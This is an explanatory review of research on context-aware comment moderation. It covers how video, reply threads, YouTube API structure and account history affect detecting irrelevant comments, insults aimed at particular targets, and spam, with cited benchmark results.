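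Understanding what a video means is harder than recognising what is in it. *MuseBench* (2026) tests this with 4,016 questions about the arts, drawn from video essays. The best of 34 model versions, Gemini-3.8-Flash, answered 59% correctly from video and text, and 65% when it also had the sound. Experts scored 87%. A filter could therefore misjudge a comment that mocks a film's clumsy symbolism, even with access to the whole film.

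### The same words over different pictures

Memes pose the same problem on a smaller scale, because each has only one picture and a few words. In 2020, Facebook released Hateful Memes, a dataset designed so that a classifier could not rely on the text alone. It includes hateful memes and harmless ones with the same words over a different picture. A merely unkind meme can work the same way: "Look how many people love you" is friendly over a cheering crowd but cruel over an empty desert.

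A classifier that receives only the text of such a pair gets exactly one of the two memes right. Its irreducible error on the pair is therefore 50%, the highest possible with two labels. Pictures alone aren't enough either, since the desert is harmless with a different caption. The dataset also contains unpaired memes, so a text-only classifier can score somewhat above 50% overall.

*Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) compared classifiers on Facebook's dataset and two others, and those that used both text and image consistently beat those that used only one. But using both does not guarantee good results. In *GatedCLIP* (2026), a simple combination of text and image features got 50% of the Hateful Memes validation set right, no better than chance, and a more elaborate method got 59%. Both used CLIP, a fairly small model that matches images with text, so they are weak evidence about the best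 current systems.

Leading general-purpose models have done better on other meme collections but are still well short of perfect. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) tested high-scoring models from an April 2026 leaderboard on the image and text of 354 memes from the HarMeme dataset. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 79% accuracy. In *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026), Gemini-3 received both the meme and its accompanying post and got 73% right. A Qwen model with only eight billion parameters got 86%.

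Gemini was right 86% of the time when it called something hateful (its precision), but it missed 40% of the hateful items (a recall of 60%). It may have applied a narrower definition of hate than the annotators did, in which case a clearer rule could help.

The relative importance of words and pictures in detecting hateful videos varies between datasets. *HateMM* (Das, Raj and colleagues, 2023) labelled about 43 hours of video from BitChute, a video-hosting site, and found that using text, sound and pictures together improved macro-F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, by about 5.7% over the best single channel. On the same dataset, *Towards a Robust Framework for Multimodal Hate Detection* (2025) reports an F1 score of 0.79 for text alone and 0.85 for all three channels. *CLARA* (2026) tested a newer system on four datasets by removing one channel at a time. Accuracy fell most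 without text on three datasets and without pictures on the fourth.

Pipal and colleagues found less benefit from video on 400 of the HateMM clips. No form of video input beat the extracted text by more than 0.02, although removing the sound from the video input lowered scores by 0.10 to 0.21. Much of the hate in these clips is probably spoken, so a good transcript already contains it. For a comment filter, a transcript would often be enough to judge a comment such as "he's right about them", which may be harmless or hateful depending on what the speaker has just said.

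### Comments judged with their video

*A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings* (Gaim, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison of classifying comments with and without information about the video. The researchers collected YouTube comments in Tigrinya, a language with about 10 million speakers, mainly in Eritrea and Ethiopia, and native speakers labelled them as abusive or not. The researchers then asked language models to classify 900 test comments, half of them abusive, first from the comment alone and then with the video's title and a machine-written description of what it showed. They ran both conditions with and without labelled examples in the prompt.

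| Model | Comment only, no examples | With video, no examples | Comment only, with examples | With video and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 75% | 72% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 59% | 72% | 79% | 78% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61% | 53% | 49% | 47% |

The scores are macro-F1. Gaim and colleagues describe the gains for the two larger models as consistent, but adding video context slightly lowered Sonnet's score when it also had examples. Those examples had raised its score by 20 points, though they contained nothing about the video being judged. The 13-point gain from video context alone may therefore come partly from a better sense of what the annotators counted as abuse, rather than from facts about each video. The small Gemma model did worse with the extra text in both cases. All of these models are now old, and Tigrinya was difficult for them, so the changes may differ in size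 for current models or for English.

Gaim and colleagues also trained five smaller classifiers. Adding the video's title made all five less accurate at classifying abuse but more accurate at identifying the comment's topic, such as politics or religion, though only by 0.3 to 2 percentage points. A title is a better clue to what a comment is about than to whether it is abusive, so video context may help more with judging relevance than these abuse scores suggest.

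The *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, describes a test that is closer to everyday moderation. A model receives a video's cover image, title, speech transcript and one comment, and decides whether the comment is pornographic. In one example, a viewer says that watching a woman dance gives him "a special feeling", and the correct answer is no. Kuaishou's own model got 72% right, and three other models of similar size got between 56% and 68%. Random guessing would get 50%. The models had the context in every case, so these scores don't show how much it helped.

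Sometimes a researcher can put the context into the fixed instructions. *Harassment on TikTok* (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to label comments as supporting, opposing or neutral towards the video creator's perspective. Its prompt included the context that the videos were about harassment, which was true of the whole collection. That helps with "You're overreacting, it's not that serious", which the prompt gives as an example of opposition. But the videos make different arguments, and "I completely disagree with her" could mean opposition to the creator or, if "her" is someone the video criticises, support. The prompt also puts comments that change the subject under "neutral", along with those the model cannot confidently classify. A creator who wanted to remove irrelevant comments would need to separate these two groups.

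### Finding the right moment

A long video may have an hour of speech, most of which has nothing to do with a given comment. *VidTutorAssistant* (2026), a system that answers viewers' questions about programming tutorials, deals with this by searching the transcript:

1. GPT-4 decides whether the comment is a question. Thanks and general feedback skip the search.
2. GPT-4 rewrites the question as a search query.
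3. The system converts the query and each segment of the transcript into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and finds the segment most similar to the query.
4. It passes on that segment, the ones next to it, and the first and last segments of the video, which give a sense of the whole.

A relevance filter could use the same method, but it would have to run the search on every comment, because irrelevant comments aren't always questions. It also couldn't treat the best match as proof of relevance. Some segment is always the closest, even when the comment is about bridges and the video is a soup recipe, so the model would still have to judge whether the match was good enough. When a comment gives a timestamp, as in "the bridge at 4:10 is wrong", looking up the segment at 4:10 would be more reliable than searching for similar words.

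Danmaku, popular on the Chinese site Bilibili, are comments that scroll across the picture at the point in the video where viewers posted them. *Let the Bullets Fly* (2026) examined danmaku on 100 short news videos and compared their meaning with both the surrounding segment and the whole video. The number of comments peaked about 7% of the way through, for both real and fake news. The researchers used the comments to help detect fake videos, but the timing would be just as useful to a filter that uses the video to judge comments. The filter should probably include a few seconds of video from before the comment appeared, since viewers need time to type.

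*Understanding Toxic Interaction Across User and Video Clusters in Social Video Platforms* (2025) scored danmaku (timed comments) and ordinary comments with Perspective. Because Perspective works only on text, it cannot identify a remark that is insulting only because of who is on screen at that moment.

Livestreams are harder because the filter has to act while the video is still happening. Users of Twitch, a livestreaming site, post more than 29 billion chat messages a year. Much of the chat consists of emotes, small pictures whose meanings regular viewers know. *ToxiTwitch* (2026) notes that the same emote can be a joke in one channel and harassment in another, depending on the streamer, the audience and the conversation. The paper explores feeding a language model's numerical representation of the chat into a smaller, faster classifier.

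A live filter also has to choose which video frames to use. *Semantic Frame Aggregation-based Transformer for Live Video Comment Generation* (2025) describes a comment-writing system that gives more weight to frames related to what viewers are currently discussing. A filter that judges comments could choose frames in the same way. However, if the whole chat has gone off topic, the frames that match it are a poor guide to what the stream is about.

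### Few direct tests of relevance

Few studies test whether a model can tell that a comment is irrelevant to its video, and fewer still compare results with and without the video. Most of the work above concerns abuse, hate or the video itself. The PluRule benchmark, which tests models on online communities' own rules, includes rules about relevance but excludes video posts.

*SimTube* (2024) describes a system that simulates audience comments so that creators can get feedback before publishing a video. To evaluate it, the researchers had language models rate each comment's relevance to a summary of the video, from 0 to 100. The generated comments scored significantly higher than real ones. This may be because real viewers post more irrelevant comments, but they also make jokes, thank the creator and mention details that a summary leaves out. A filter that required a high score might therefore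 favour comments that restate the video over comments from people who had watched it closely.

Multiple-choice tests don't have to define relevance. *SNS-Bench-VL* (2025) has a model pick which of four replies a user really wrote to a social media post. In a harder version, the model also receives an earlier comment and has to pick the real reply to that comment. Both versions are easier than filtering in one respect, because exactly one option is always right. A filter has to judge each comment separately, and a video may have a hundred relevant comments or none.

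The data for a direct test already exist. *YTCommentVerse* (Dutta and Khan, 2025) contains more than 32 million YouTube comments from 178,000 videos and gives the video ID and category for each comment. Researchers could show a model each comment with its own video, with another video from the same category, and with no video. Using the same category matters because telling two guitar lessons apart is much harder than telling a guitar lesson from a soup recipe. People would still have to label each pair as relevant or not, because "great video!" fits both videos and some comments are irrelevant to the video they were posted under.

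## Insults in a thread: who is being attacked

With insults, the missing fact is more likely to be in the other comments than in the video. One creator who tested Puffin, a woman whose lifestyle channel has more than a million subscribers, made a filter for personal attacks. It caught comments from two viewers who were insulting each other in a thread. Wang and colleagues report that these were personal attacks, but that the filter did not distinguish them from attacks on her.

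The model had read the insults correctly but lacked their target, which no rewording of the rule could have supplied.

### How a reader finds the target

Suppose a viewer called Priya writes "@Leo he called you a talentless clown and you thanked him" under a comedian's video. Her comment contains an insult, but someone reading the thread can quickly work out that it isn't hers:

1. The reader checks who wrote the comment. Priya hasn't posted in this thread before, so she probably isn't answering an attack on herself.
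2. The reader checks which comment it answers. Priya is replying to Sam, so "you" would normally mean Sam.
3. The reader looks for a name or mention, which can override the reply link. Priya starts with "@Leo", so "you" means Leo.
4. The reader works out the other pronouns. "He" can't be Leo, because Priya is talking to Leo, so it is probably Sam.
5. The reader checks whether the words are a quotation. "He called you" suggests that they are, and Sam's comment does contain "talentless clown".

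If Leo is the comedian, the comment his filter should catch is Sam's.

A filter that receives only Priya's comment can do part of this, because the mention and "he called you" are both in the text. It can't confirm who "he" is or whether Leo is the comedian unless the rule names the comedian.

Knowing whether a comment is a reply helps identify who is being attacked, but it isn't always enough. "You" in a comment posted directly under a video usually means the creator, but in "if you laughed at this, you're an idiot" it means the audience. A reply to another viewer may attack the creator in the third person, as in "don't bother asking, she's a fraud".

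### One comment, four meanings

A hypothetical thread has four comments under a video of its creator baking a lemon cake. Ana starts the thread, and Carla ends it by replying "You're a disgrace" to the comment just above hers. The table gives four versions of the first three comments.

| The first three comments | What Carla's comment is | Does it break "no attacks on me"? | Does it break "no insults"? |
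|---|---|---|---|
| Ana asks whether the recipe is original. Ben says the creator copied it from his grandmother's blog. The creator replies that nobody reads his grandmother's blog. | An attack on the creator | Yes | Yes |
| Ana says her cake collapsed. The creator asks what went wrong. Ana says she forgot the eggs. | An attack on Ana | No | Yes |
| Ana says she baked the cake for Carla's birthday. Carla asks where it is. Ana admits that she ate it on the train. | A joke between friends | No | Probably not |
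| Ana says her cake collapsed. The creator tells her to try again. Ben says Ana is too stupid to own an oven. | A defence of Ana, aimed at Ben | No | Yes, unless the rule allows it |

If the creator's rule is "no attacks on me" and the filter receives only "You're a disgrace", catching the comment is wrong in three of the four versions, but leaving it alone misses the one attack the creator wanted to catch.

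Knowing who an insult targets isn't always enough to judge it. Carla is talking to Ana both when Ana forgets the eggs and when Ana eats the birthday cake, but in the cake thread they are friends. A filter can detect the friendship only if its input shows that the same Carla asked about the cake and wrote the last comment. When Carla defends Ana by insulting Ben, the filter needs Ben's comment to identify her reason. The filter's creator also has to decide whether her rule covers insults to bullies, because the thread doesn't contain that answer.

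### Attackers, victims and defenders

The Contextual Abuse Dataset, which Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues presented in *Introducing CAD* (2021), was an early attempt to record the target as well as the abuse. Trained annotators read about 25,000 Reddit posts and comments in order, with the earlier part of each conversation in view. When a comment attacked an identifiable person, they noted whether that person was part of the thread. They found 560 attacks on someone in the thread and 552 on someone outside it, such as a politician.

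These labels would only partly solve the YouTube creator's problem. A quarrel between two viewers and an attack on a creator who had joined the conversation would both count as abuse of someone in the thread. A creator can also be the obvious target of a comment under her video without having posted in the thread.

When the annotators needed earlier comments, they usually used them to find out whom a pronoun such as "they" referred to, or to recognise support for someone else's abuse. For example, "Go do it!" sounds harmless on its own, but it encourages violence when it replies to a person who wants to shoot members of some group. Some cases required several earlier comments rather than just one.

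Vidgen and colleagues also trained BERT on the dataset, giving it only the text of each comment. For abuse of identity groups, such as women or Muslims, it detected 60% of the cases that annotators had recognised from the comment alone, but only 25% of those for which they had needed the thread. The comments that needed the thread may also have been worded more subtly, so the missing thread may not explain the whole gap. The model detected about 49% of attacks on people in the thread and about 49% of attacks on people outside it, but it didn't have to tell the two apart.

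Defenders are especially easy to misjudge without the comment they are answering. Yu and colleagues had raters label Reddit replies with and without the parent comment. Of the replies labelled counter-hate when the parent was visible, raters who saw only the reply labelled 19% hate and 55% neutral. One of these counter-hate replies was "You're a sick person", which looks like a plain insult but answered someone who had told another user to go and watch incest porn.

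The parent comment can also reveal an attack. "Found the short guy!" seemed neutral by itself, but it was a sneer at a man who had just said he was of average height.

Yu and colleagues then trained RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, with and without the parent comment. Adding it raised the F1 score from 0.38 to 0.44 for counter-hate and from 0.56 to 0.59 for hate. In a sample of the errors this fixed, 48% involved replies that lacked the necessary information on their own. Context also allowed a new kind of mistake, as when their best model labelled "I have lost all respect for her" as hate, probably because the reply agreed with a hateful parent comment. RoBERTa is an old model, so these small gains are weak evidence of how well current models use a thread.

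Sikdar, Kilroy and colleagues (2025), in *Network Analysis of Cyberbullying Interactions on Instagram*, studied 414 posts from 2013 to 2015 with bullying in the comments. Crowd workers labelled each comment with its author's role, such as bully, victim or defender. Someone defended a victim aggressively under 72% of the posts, and a victim responded aggressively under 29%. A filter that treated every hostile comment as bullying would often punish people for defending someone.

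A user can also change roles. In the paper's example, one commenter defends somebody aggressively, then responds aggressively as a victim, then confronts a bully without aggression. A list of known bullies and victims would not capture these changes.

Even though the workers could see the post and all its comments, they tied on the role for 40% of comments. The researchers broke ties in favour of defenders and victims, so the 72% and 29% may be too high.

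*Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media* (2026), a survey of the field, describes finding these roles as a distinct task from *cyberbullying detection*, which usually means finding abusive text. It also cites work in which information about roles improved bullying detection.

### Can language models tell who is being addressed?

Identifying the target of an insult is closely related to identifying whom someone is talking to, which researchers call addressee detection. Recent studies have mostly used speech. Fukuda, Kano and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction*, used recordings of meetings in which four people acted as a design team. Given the speaker of each utterance, the model had to name the person addressed or answer "group" or "none".

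| Who judged | Utterances | Correct with earlier turns | Correct without earlier turns | Correct if always "group" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, from text | 4,051 | 52.3% | 42.5% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from text, sound and video | 347 | 61.4% | 38.3% | 28.4% |
| People, from text, sound and video | 347 | 66.6% | Not tested | 28.4% |

The two models' scores aren't directly comparable, because the smaller set contained far more utterances addressed to one person. But both models did much worse without the earlier turns, and Qwen scored lower than it would have by always answering "group". Adding one or two earlier utterances raised Qwen's accuracy a lot, and it kept rising until the model had about 40.

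Turning off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning lowered its accuracy by 5 percentage points, about half as much as removing the earlier turns. Gemini's accuracy fell by less than 2 points without sound and video. That is encouraging for comment sections, where a filter usually has only the text and the speakers' names.

The people may have scored low because they were not native English speakers. The official answers are also uncertain, since in earlier work on the same recordings, trained annotators' agreement on who was being addressed was only about 0.45 to 0.56 (Krippendorff's alpha).

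*BEARING* (November 2026) reports similarly modest results. Its best models were right on 55% to 56% of utterances, compared with 47.2% for always answering "group". Naming the last other person to speak was right 42.4% of the time. That guess is always wrong when someone addresses the group, so it must have been right on about 80% of the remaining 52.8% of utterances. So the hard part is often deciding whether the speaker means one person or everyone. The same problem arises in comment threads, where "you're pathetic" could be aimed at one viewer or at all of them.

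A high score can also hide a failure to identify the addressee. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026) cites a test on three-person conversations in which GPT-4o identified the addressee correctly 80.9% of the time. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 80.6%. In examples from *An LLM Benchmark for Addressee Recognition in Multi-modal Multi-party Dialogue* (2025), GPT-4o identified the addressee of an explicit question, but in two other cases it answered that nobody in particular was being addressed when someone was. GPT-4o is now old, but a filter that made the same mistake would miss attacks that don't name their target.

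None of these studies tested insults in comment threads. In some ways, the target is easier to identify in a comment than in speech, because people can use a reply button or mention someone by name, and many insults are probably aimed at one person. But a popular thread may have dozens of participants and several quarrels at once, with hours between a comment and its reply.

### What gets lost when a thread becomes a list

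A developer can give a model the thread by pasting all the comments into the prompt as plain text. This may leave out the reply links, the authors' names and the order of the comments, and any deleted comments will probably be missing already.

Without reply links, the model has to infer which comment each person is answering. Sikdar and colleagues faced a similar problem when they turned Instagram comments into networks. They connected each bully's comment to every victim already in the conversation, and each aggressive defender's comment to every bully. That may be good enough for studying broad patterns, but in a thread with two separate quarrels it would show people attacking users they weren't addressing.

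Names matter even if the model knows nothing else about the people. Without them, the birthday joke looks like a stranger calling Ana a disgrace for eating a cake. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* cites evidence that models identify roles in a conversation less accurately when researchers anonymise the characters. Consistent labels can protect privacy while showing which comments come from the same person. Yu and colleagues replaced usernames with "User_A" and "User_B". In *Moderating Harm*, Muminovic (2025) tested language models on YouTube comments and used neutral placeholders such as "UserNameProtected". If everyone gets the same placeholder, the model can't tell two people apart.

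The order of the comments distinguishes an attack from a response. If Carla had written "You're a disgrace" before Ben insulted Ana, she could not have been defending Ana from him. Time stamps show this order if the developer includes them.

Deleted comments are harder to recover. Ye, Sikka and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Content Moderation*, explain that a Reddit comment loses its original text once a moderator removes it or its author deletes it, so they saved comments as people posted them and later checked which ones were gone. Arctera's software for recording online activity can't capture deleted YouTube comments because of limits in YouTube's developer interface, according to its documentation, *Activities Captured* (2026).

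A filter can cause this problem by removing a comment. If it correctly removes Ben's insult and then rereads the thread to judge Carla's reply, the comment she was answering is gone. Her "You're a disgrace" now seems aimed at Ana, or at the creator, who had just told Ana to try again. To avoid this, the filter has to keep a copy of what it removes.

### What YouTube records about replies

Outside software reads comments through the YouTube Data API, Google's interface for developers. According to Google's *Comments* reference page, the API provides each comment's text and time of posting, its author's name and channel ID, and the ID of the channel the comment belongs to. A filter can therefore recognise the creator's own comments by checking whether the two channel IDs match.

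A reply also comes with a parent ID, but this may not identify the comment the person was answering. Google says YouTube supports replies only to top-level comments, which are posted directly under the video, but may support replies to replies in the future. Debian's copy of the documentation for Google's software library describes the parent ID as the ID of the top-level comment.

In all four versions of the cake thread, the recorded parent of Carla's comment would therefore be Ana's opening comment. A filter given only these two comments would misread two of the four versions. Carla's attack on the creator would look like an attack on Ana for asking about the recipe, and her defence of Ana would look like an attack on Ana for her collapsed cake. Supplying the parent comment would make these mistakes more likely, because it would seem to establish that Ana was the target.

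Viewers can see more of the structure. YouTube's *The latest news we announced in October* says that threaded comments, introduced in October 2025, make it easier to keep track of replies. Tech-ish, a technology site, reported that the threads have up to three levels of replies, after which YouTube shows further replies in a flat list.

The API's documentation does not yet cover replies to replies, and Google's log of changes to the API, which runs to 27 August 2026, lists no support for them. The API may return more than its documentation describes, so a developer would need to test it on a real thread.

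The list of replies may also be incomplete. According to Google's *CommentThreads*, a request for a thread may return only some of its replies, along with the total number. If the total is higher than the number returned, the filter has to request the rest separately.

A developer can still reconstruct much of a thread from the names, times and text. Some people begin a reply with the other person's name, which shows whom they are addressing. When a reply doesn't begin with a name, the model has to infer the target from the conversation, as in the meeting studies.

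### When the target matters less

Filtering is easier for a creator who wants no insults of any kind under her videos. Her filter for personal attacks should have caught both quarrelling viewers, and it could have done so from their words alone. In the cake thread, only the birthday joke would clearly require reading the earlier comments, unless she wanted to make an exception for people defending others.

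Muminovic tested how well three models apply such a rule to one comment at a time. He collected 5,080 comments from four YouTube videos and asked the models whether each contained cyberbullying, harassment or harmful language. GPT-4.1 had 89% precision and 84% recall. Claude 3 Opus was more cautious, with 92% precision and 72% recall, while Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged more comments, with 77% precision and 88% recall. The labels did not record whom each comment attacked, so we can't tell from these scores whether the models could pick out attacks on the creator.

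GPT-4.1's precision would be lower on most channels, because Muminovic chose videos with a lot of abuse, and 26% of the comments in his collection were harmful. If only 2% had been harmful and GPT-4.1 had made errors at the same rates, its precision would have been about 31%. The collection also lacks comments that had already been removed, which may have included the most obvious abuse.

The prompt included an instruction to "understand the context", but the comment was the only part of the thread it included. All three models flagged "Y'all are so toxic", which the human reviewers considered harmless. In a thread full of bullying, that comment might well be a defence of the victim.

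Even a rule against all insults would miss some attacks. "Found the short guy!" contains no insulting word, and a filter would need the comment above it to detect that the remark was meant to hurt.

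## Spam: when the evidence is the author's record

Some kinds of spam can't be identified even with the video and the whole thread. Creators who tested Puffin wanted the author's comment count to help them catch spam, and they also asked for each comment's likes and dislikes. Wang and colleagues recommend research on such contextual information but did not test whether it would have improved the filters.

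"Great video, this helped me so much" is a kind comment under a video about repairing bicycles, but it is spam if one account posts it under 300 videos about bicycles, tax returns and make-up. Whether the comment is spam depends on what else the account has posted.

YouTube defines spam partly by the author's record. Its *Spam Policy* bans "high-volume, repetitive, or deceptive comments" that drive traffic or engagement, and gives the example of posting similar "check out my channel" messages across hundreds of videos. A rule-prompted classifier given this policy and one such message could recognise self-promotion but could not determine whether the author had posted repeatedly or in high volume.

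### Spam in the words and spam in the record

A rule-prompted classifier can often catch spam from the comment alone when the text links to a fake shop, puts a phone number beside a promise of easy profits, or is plainly an advertisement. Other spam looks ordinary until someone checks how often and when the account posts, how old it is, or which other accounts it works with.

A few simple counts capture much of this second kind.

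| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate count | Count the account's other comments that share most of their words with this one | The same message in fresh words each time |
| Peak comments per hour | Find the busiest hour in the account's record | A campaign that divides its comments among many accounts |
| Share promoting one site | Divide the comments that promote the site by all the account's comments | Links on the account's profile page |

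To count near-duplicates, a program can divide the number of words two comments share by the number of distinct words in the pair. "Great video, this helped me so much" and "Great video, this really helped me so much" share seven of eight words, or 0.875, so a cut-off of 0.8 would count them as near-duplicates. The number of comments in an account's busiest hour is more useful than its hourly average, because an account that posts 60 comments in one hour and nothing else for 30 days averages fewer than 0.1 comments per hour.

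Ordinary software can do this counting at almost no cost, while the language model in the Puffin field study cost an estimated $20 to $30 per creator per week.

The author's record is harder to get. If an account comments once on each of 300 channels, each creator's filter has only one comment to count. Na, Cho and Shin (2023) point out in *Evolving Bots* that YouTube does not publish data on users' commenting activity, so only YouTube can use it. A tool like Puffin could count an author's comments on the creator's own channel, but not the total across all channels that would expose this account.

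### One promotional post in ten

Suppose a creator allows each viewer to promote their own work in at most one in ten of the comments they've posted on her channel in the past 90 days. Three viewers each write, "I made a longer video about this, it's on my channel."

| Viewer | Comments in 90 days, including this one | Promotional comments | Share | Over the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 40 | 3 | 7.5% | No |
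| Eli | 12 | 3 | 25% | Yes |
| Farah | 1 | 1 | 100% | Yes, by the arithmetic |

A classifier could correctly label all three comments as promotional, but it could not determine which ones to remove without each author's two counts.

Farah's case shows that the rule also needs better wording. Anyone whose first comment mentions their own work has a promotional share of 100%, so the creator might apply the limit only after someone has posted ten comments. The rule also gives Eli a reason to post filler, because 18 comments like "Great video!" would bring him back to exactly 10%.

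The counts also depend on the classifier labelling each earlier comment correctly. If it catches every promotion but mislabels 5% of ordinary comments as promotional, someone with Dana's record would appear to have nearly five promotional comments on average instead of three, a share of about 12%. A small error rate on single comments could therefore put a viewer who followed the rule over the limit.

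### What exposed scam accounts on YouTube

Spammers on YouTube have long spread their comments over many accounts. *Network Analysis of Recurring YouTube Spam Campaigns* (2012) describes a campaign for cheap clothing and sports merchandise that rotated 24 accounts and kept creating new ones. Its comments contained the shops' web addresses, so readers could at least see what the spammers were selling.

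The bots that Na and colleagues studied were much harder to recognise. They posted friendly comments related to the video and put the scam link on their own profile page, where a curious viewer might click on it. The researchers found them as follows:

1. They collected 22.5 million comments from 45,322 videos by popular creators.
2. They grouped comments with very similar meanings under the same video, because the bots usually copied or lightly rewrote comments by real viewers.
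3. They visited the profiles of the accounts in these groups, about 2.5% of all commenters, and recorded any links to outside sites.
4. They set aside well-known sites and sites that only one account promoted, then checked the rest with fraud-prevention services.

This exposed 1,134 bots, which worked for 72 scam campaigns and had commented on 32% of the videos. The second step was not enough by itself, since only 64% of the comments it picked out in a labelled sample were suspicious. The link on the profile separated bots from viewers who had happened to write something similar.

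The comment count that Puffin's users asked for would have caught some of these bots. The busiest bot had commented on 479 videos, and the 18 most active reached more videos than the least active 75% combined. But half of the bots had commented on fewer than seven videos, as an ordinary fan might.

Some of the bots also replied to each other, apparently to push their comments up the page. In one campaign, 60 of the 63 bots did this. These replies were almost always the first ones a comment received. They were about as close in meaning to the original comment as replies from real viewers, so their text was little help in identifying them. But a filter could detect that the same accounts were repeatedly the first to reply to each other.

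Li, Rahmati and Nikiforakis (2024), in *Like, Comment, Get Scammed*, found a cruder type of scam that was usually recognisable from the comment. They recorded the comments on 20 channels every hour for six months and identified 206,306 scam comments from 10,541 accounts, about 2.3% of everything they collected. They used three filters, and some comments triggered more than one:

| Filter | Signals | Share of scam comments it caught |
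|---|---|---|
| Text | Phone numbers, certain keywords, and symbols that look like ordinary letters | 94% |
| Image | A profile picture that resembles the channel owner's | 14% |
| Timing | Replies that follow each other within 15 seconds | 5% |

Li and colleagues could only count scams that at least one of their three filters caught, so the 94% does not mean that nearly all spam on YouTube can be recognized from its wording. Their timing filter also required a contact detail or similar keyword. Bots that kept their links on their profiles, like the ones Na and colleagues found, could easily have escaped all three filters.

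The timing filter caught staged conversations. In a typical one, several accounts pretend to have made money investing, someone asks them to recommend an adviser, and another account supplies a phone number or username. Only the last comment contains an obvious sign of a scam. A filter that judged each comment separately might remove that one and leave the others, including the question that invites another scammer to answer.

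Li and colleagues also linked accounts that advertised the same contact details. The largest campaign used 112 accounts to post 4,045 comments, about 36 per account. Another used 35 accounts to post only 67 comments on six channels, about two per account. Counting comments per account would probably have missed the second campaign.

About 12% of the scam accounts changed their usernames during the study, some as many as 17 times. A filter that keeps author history should therefore store it under the account's channel ID instead of its username.

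Another way to find coordination is to study which accounts comment on the same videos. Shajari, Agarwal and Alassad (2023), in *Commenter Behavior Characterization on YouTube Channels*, used network analysis to look for "commenter mobs", groups that work together to increase engagement on certain videos. The 20 channels they studied had 294,199 commenters who wrote 596,982 comments, about two each. With so few comments per person, a group's behaviour may reveal more than any one member's.

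These studies used data from 2023 or earlier, and more recent measurements of comment spam on YouTube are scarce. In Lon.TV's *my youtube channels comment section are infested by bots* (2025), a creator describes dozens of cryptocurrency comments arriving at once from different accounts, a day or two after a video becomes popular. Switching to YouTube's "Strict" setting noticeably reduced them but did little about bots that promoted pornography. This is one creator's impression, but it suggests at least some coordinated spam still gets past YouTube's default setting.

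### Fluent machine-written comments

Na and colleagues could find bots by searching for similar text because the bots copied existing comments. They warned that future bots would use language models to write original comments, perhaps based on a video's captions, which would make this search less effective. For example, an account could post 300 comments that all mean "great video" without repeating a sentence.

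The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) goes further and calls bot detection from grammar errors or simple repetition obsolete. That is too strong, because many spammers still paste the same phone number everywhere, but good grammar is no longer evidence that a person wrote a comment.

Likes from real people don't show that a person wrote a comment, because machine-written comments can get them too. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes an AI agent that posted comments under YouTube videos about diet culture and the "manosphere", a set of online communities concerned with masculinity. Some of the comments got no response, but others received likes and replies that agreed with them, even though the account said it was an AI.

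*Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) compared how well text and account data distinguished bots from humans on 2,432 Twitter accounts, 43% of them bots. One classifier used measurements of the text in each account's profile and in one of its posts, such as length and number of links. A second used account data, including age, posting rate, followers and whether the profile was complete. Given a random bot and a random human, the text classifier scored the bot higher 83% of the time, and the account classifier did so 98% of the time. Combining both kinds of information barely improved on the account classifier.

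Katyal then altered the bots' posts to look more human, for example by removing extra links and hashtags. The text classifier's score on a held-out test set fell from 84% to 79%. In a harsher test, which replaced the text measurements with values typical of human accounts, the score fell to 47%, slightly worse than guessing. The account classifier's score had to stay at 98% in both tests because neither changed the account data.

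The gap between the two classifiers is probably wider than it would be on YouTube now. The text classifier counted features such as words and hashtags but, unlike a language model, could not understand the posts. The accounts also dated from 2017 and 2018, when verified badges were hard to get, and 46% of the humans had one, compared with 1% of the bots. X has since started selling verification. Katyal did not use a language model to rewrite the posts, and notes that there is no public, manually labeled collection of confirmed language-model bots.

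The text of a comment can also change after a filter has checked it. BuzzFeed News' *The Facebook Comment Scam That Community Moderators Can't Stop* describes scammers who posted something harmless, such as "I like this", and soon edited it into an advert for a free film. A filter could catch the advert only if it checked the comment again after the edit.

### Objections to using an author's record

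A new viewer and a throwaway account can both have almost no record. In Na and colleagues' collection, the average commenter had fewer than two comments. Katyal's account classifier did worst on the quarter of accounts with the fewest posts, although it still ranked a bot above a human 96% of the time.

As with abuse, precision falls when spammers are rare. Katyal's account classifier caught 88% of bots and wrongly flagged 3.4% of humans, in data where 43% of accounts were bots. If 2% had been bots, only about 35% of the accounts it flagged would have been bots. Some Reddit communities accept the risk of blocking real people and set a minimum account age, but a creator with a small channel may not want to turn away her first hundred viewers.

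High comment counts have the opposite problem, because devoted fans comment a lot too. Zhong and colleagues found that creators sometimes struggle with "needy follower overload", where members of their own community demand too much attention. A creator may want help with these viewers, but a filter that relied on comment volume could wrongly treat them as spammers.

An old account may not be trustworthy. Bouma-Sims and Reaves (2021), in *A First Look at Scams on YouTube*, found signs that scammers had taken over channels that once hosted home videos and had been inactive for years. Spammers can also buy old accounts with believable histories. Katyal suggested looking for a sudden change in behaviour, such as six years of quiet posts about a hobby followed by six weeks of coordinated political messages, but did not test the idea.

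*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* describes a system called StyloCPA that looks for sudden changes in an account's writing style, which may mean that someone has sold or automated it. The system could wrongly flag a viewer who starts using a language model to correct her English, because her style would also change overnight. Katyal cites research showing that bot detectors' false alarms can fall more heavily on non-English speakers and users of minority dialects, and recommends that a person review the results before anyone acts on them.

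A record can also count against someone long after they have stopped misbehaving. On YouTube, a channel that receives a warning can take a short training course, after which the warning expires in 90 days if the channel doesn't break the same policy again. YouTube may terminate a channel that gets three strikes within 90 days. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *YouTube is testing new fixes for spam violations* that YouTube is also trying out letting channels edit or delete videos that may break its spam rules. A comment filter could likewise count only violations from the past 90 days, though a patient spammer could wait for old violations to expire.

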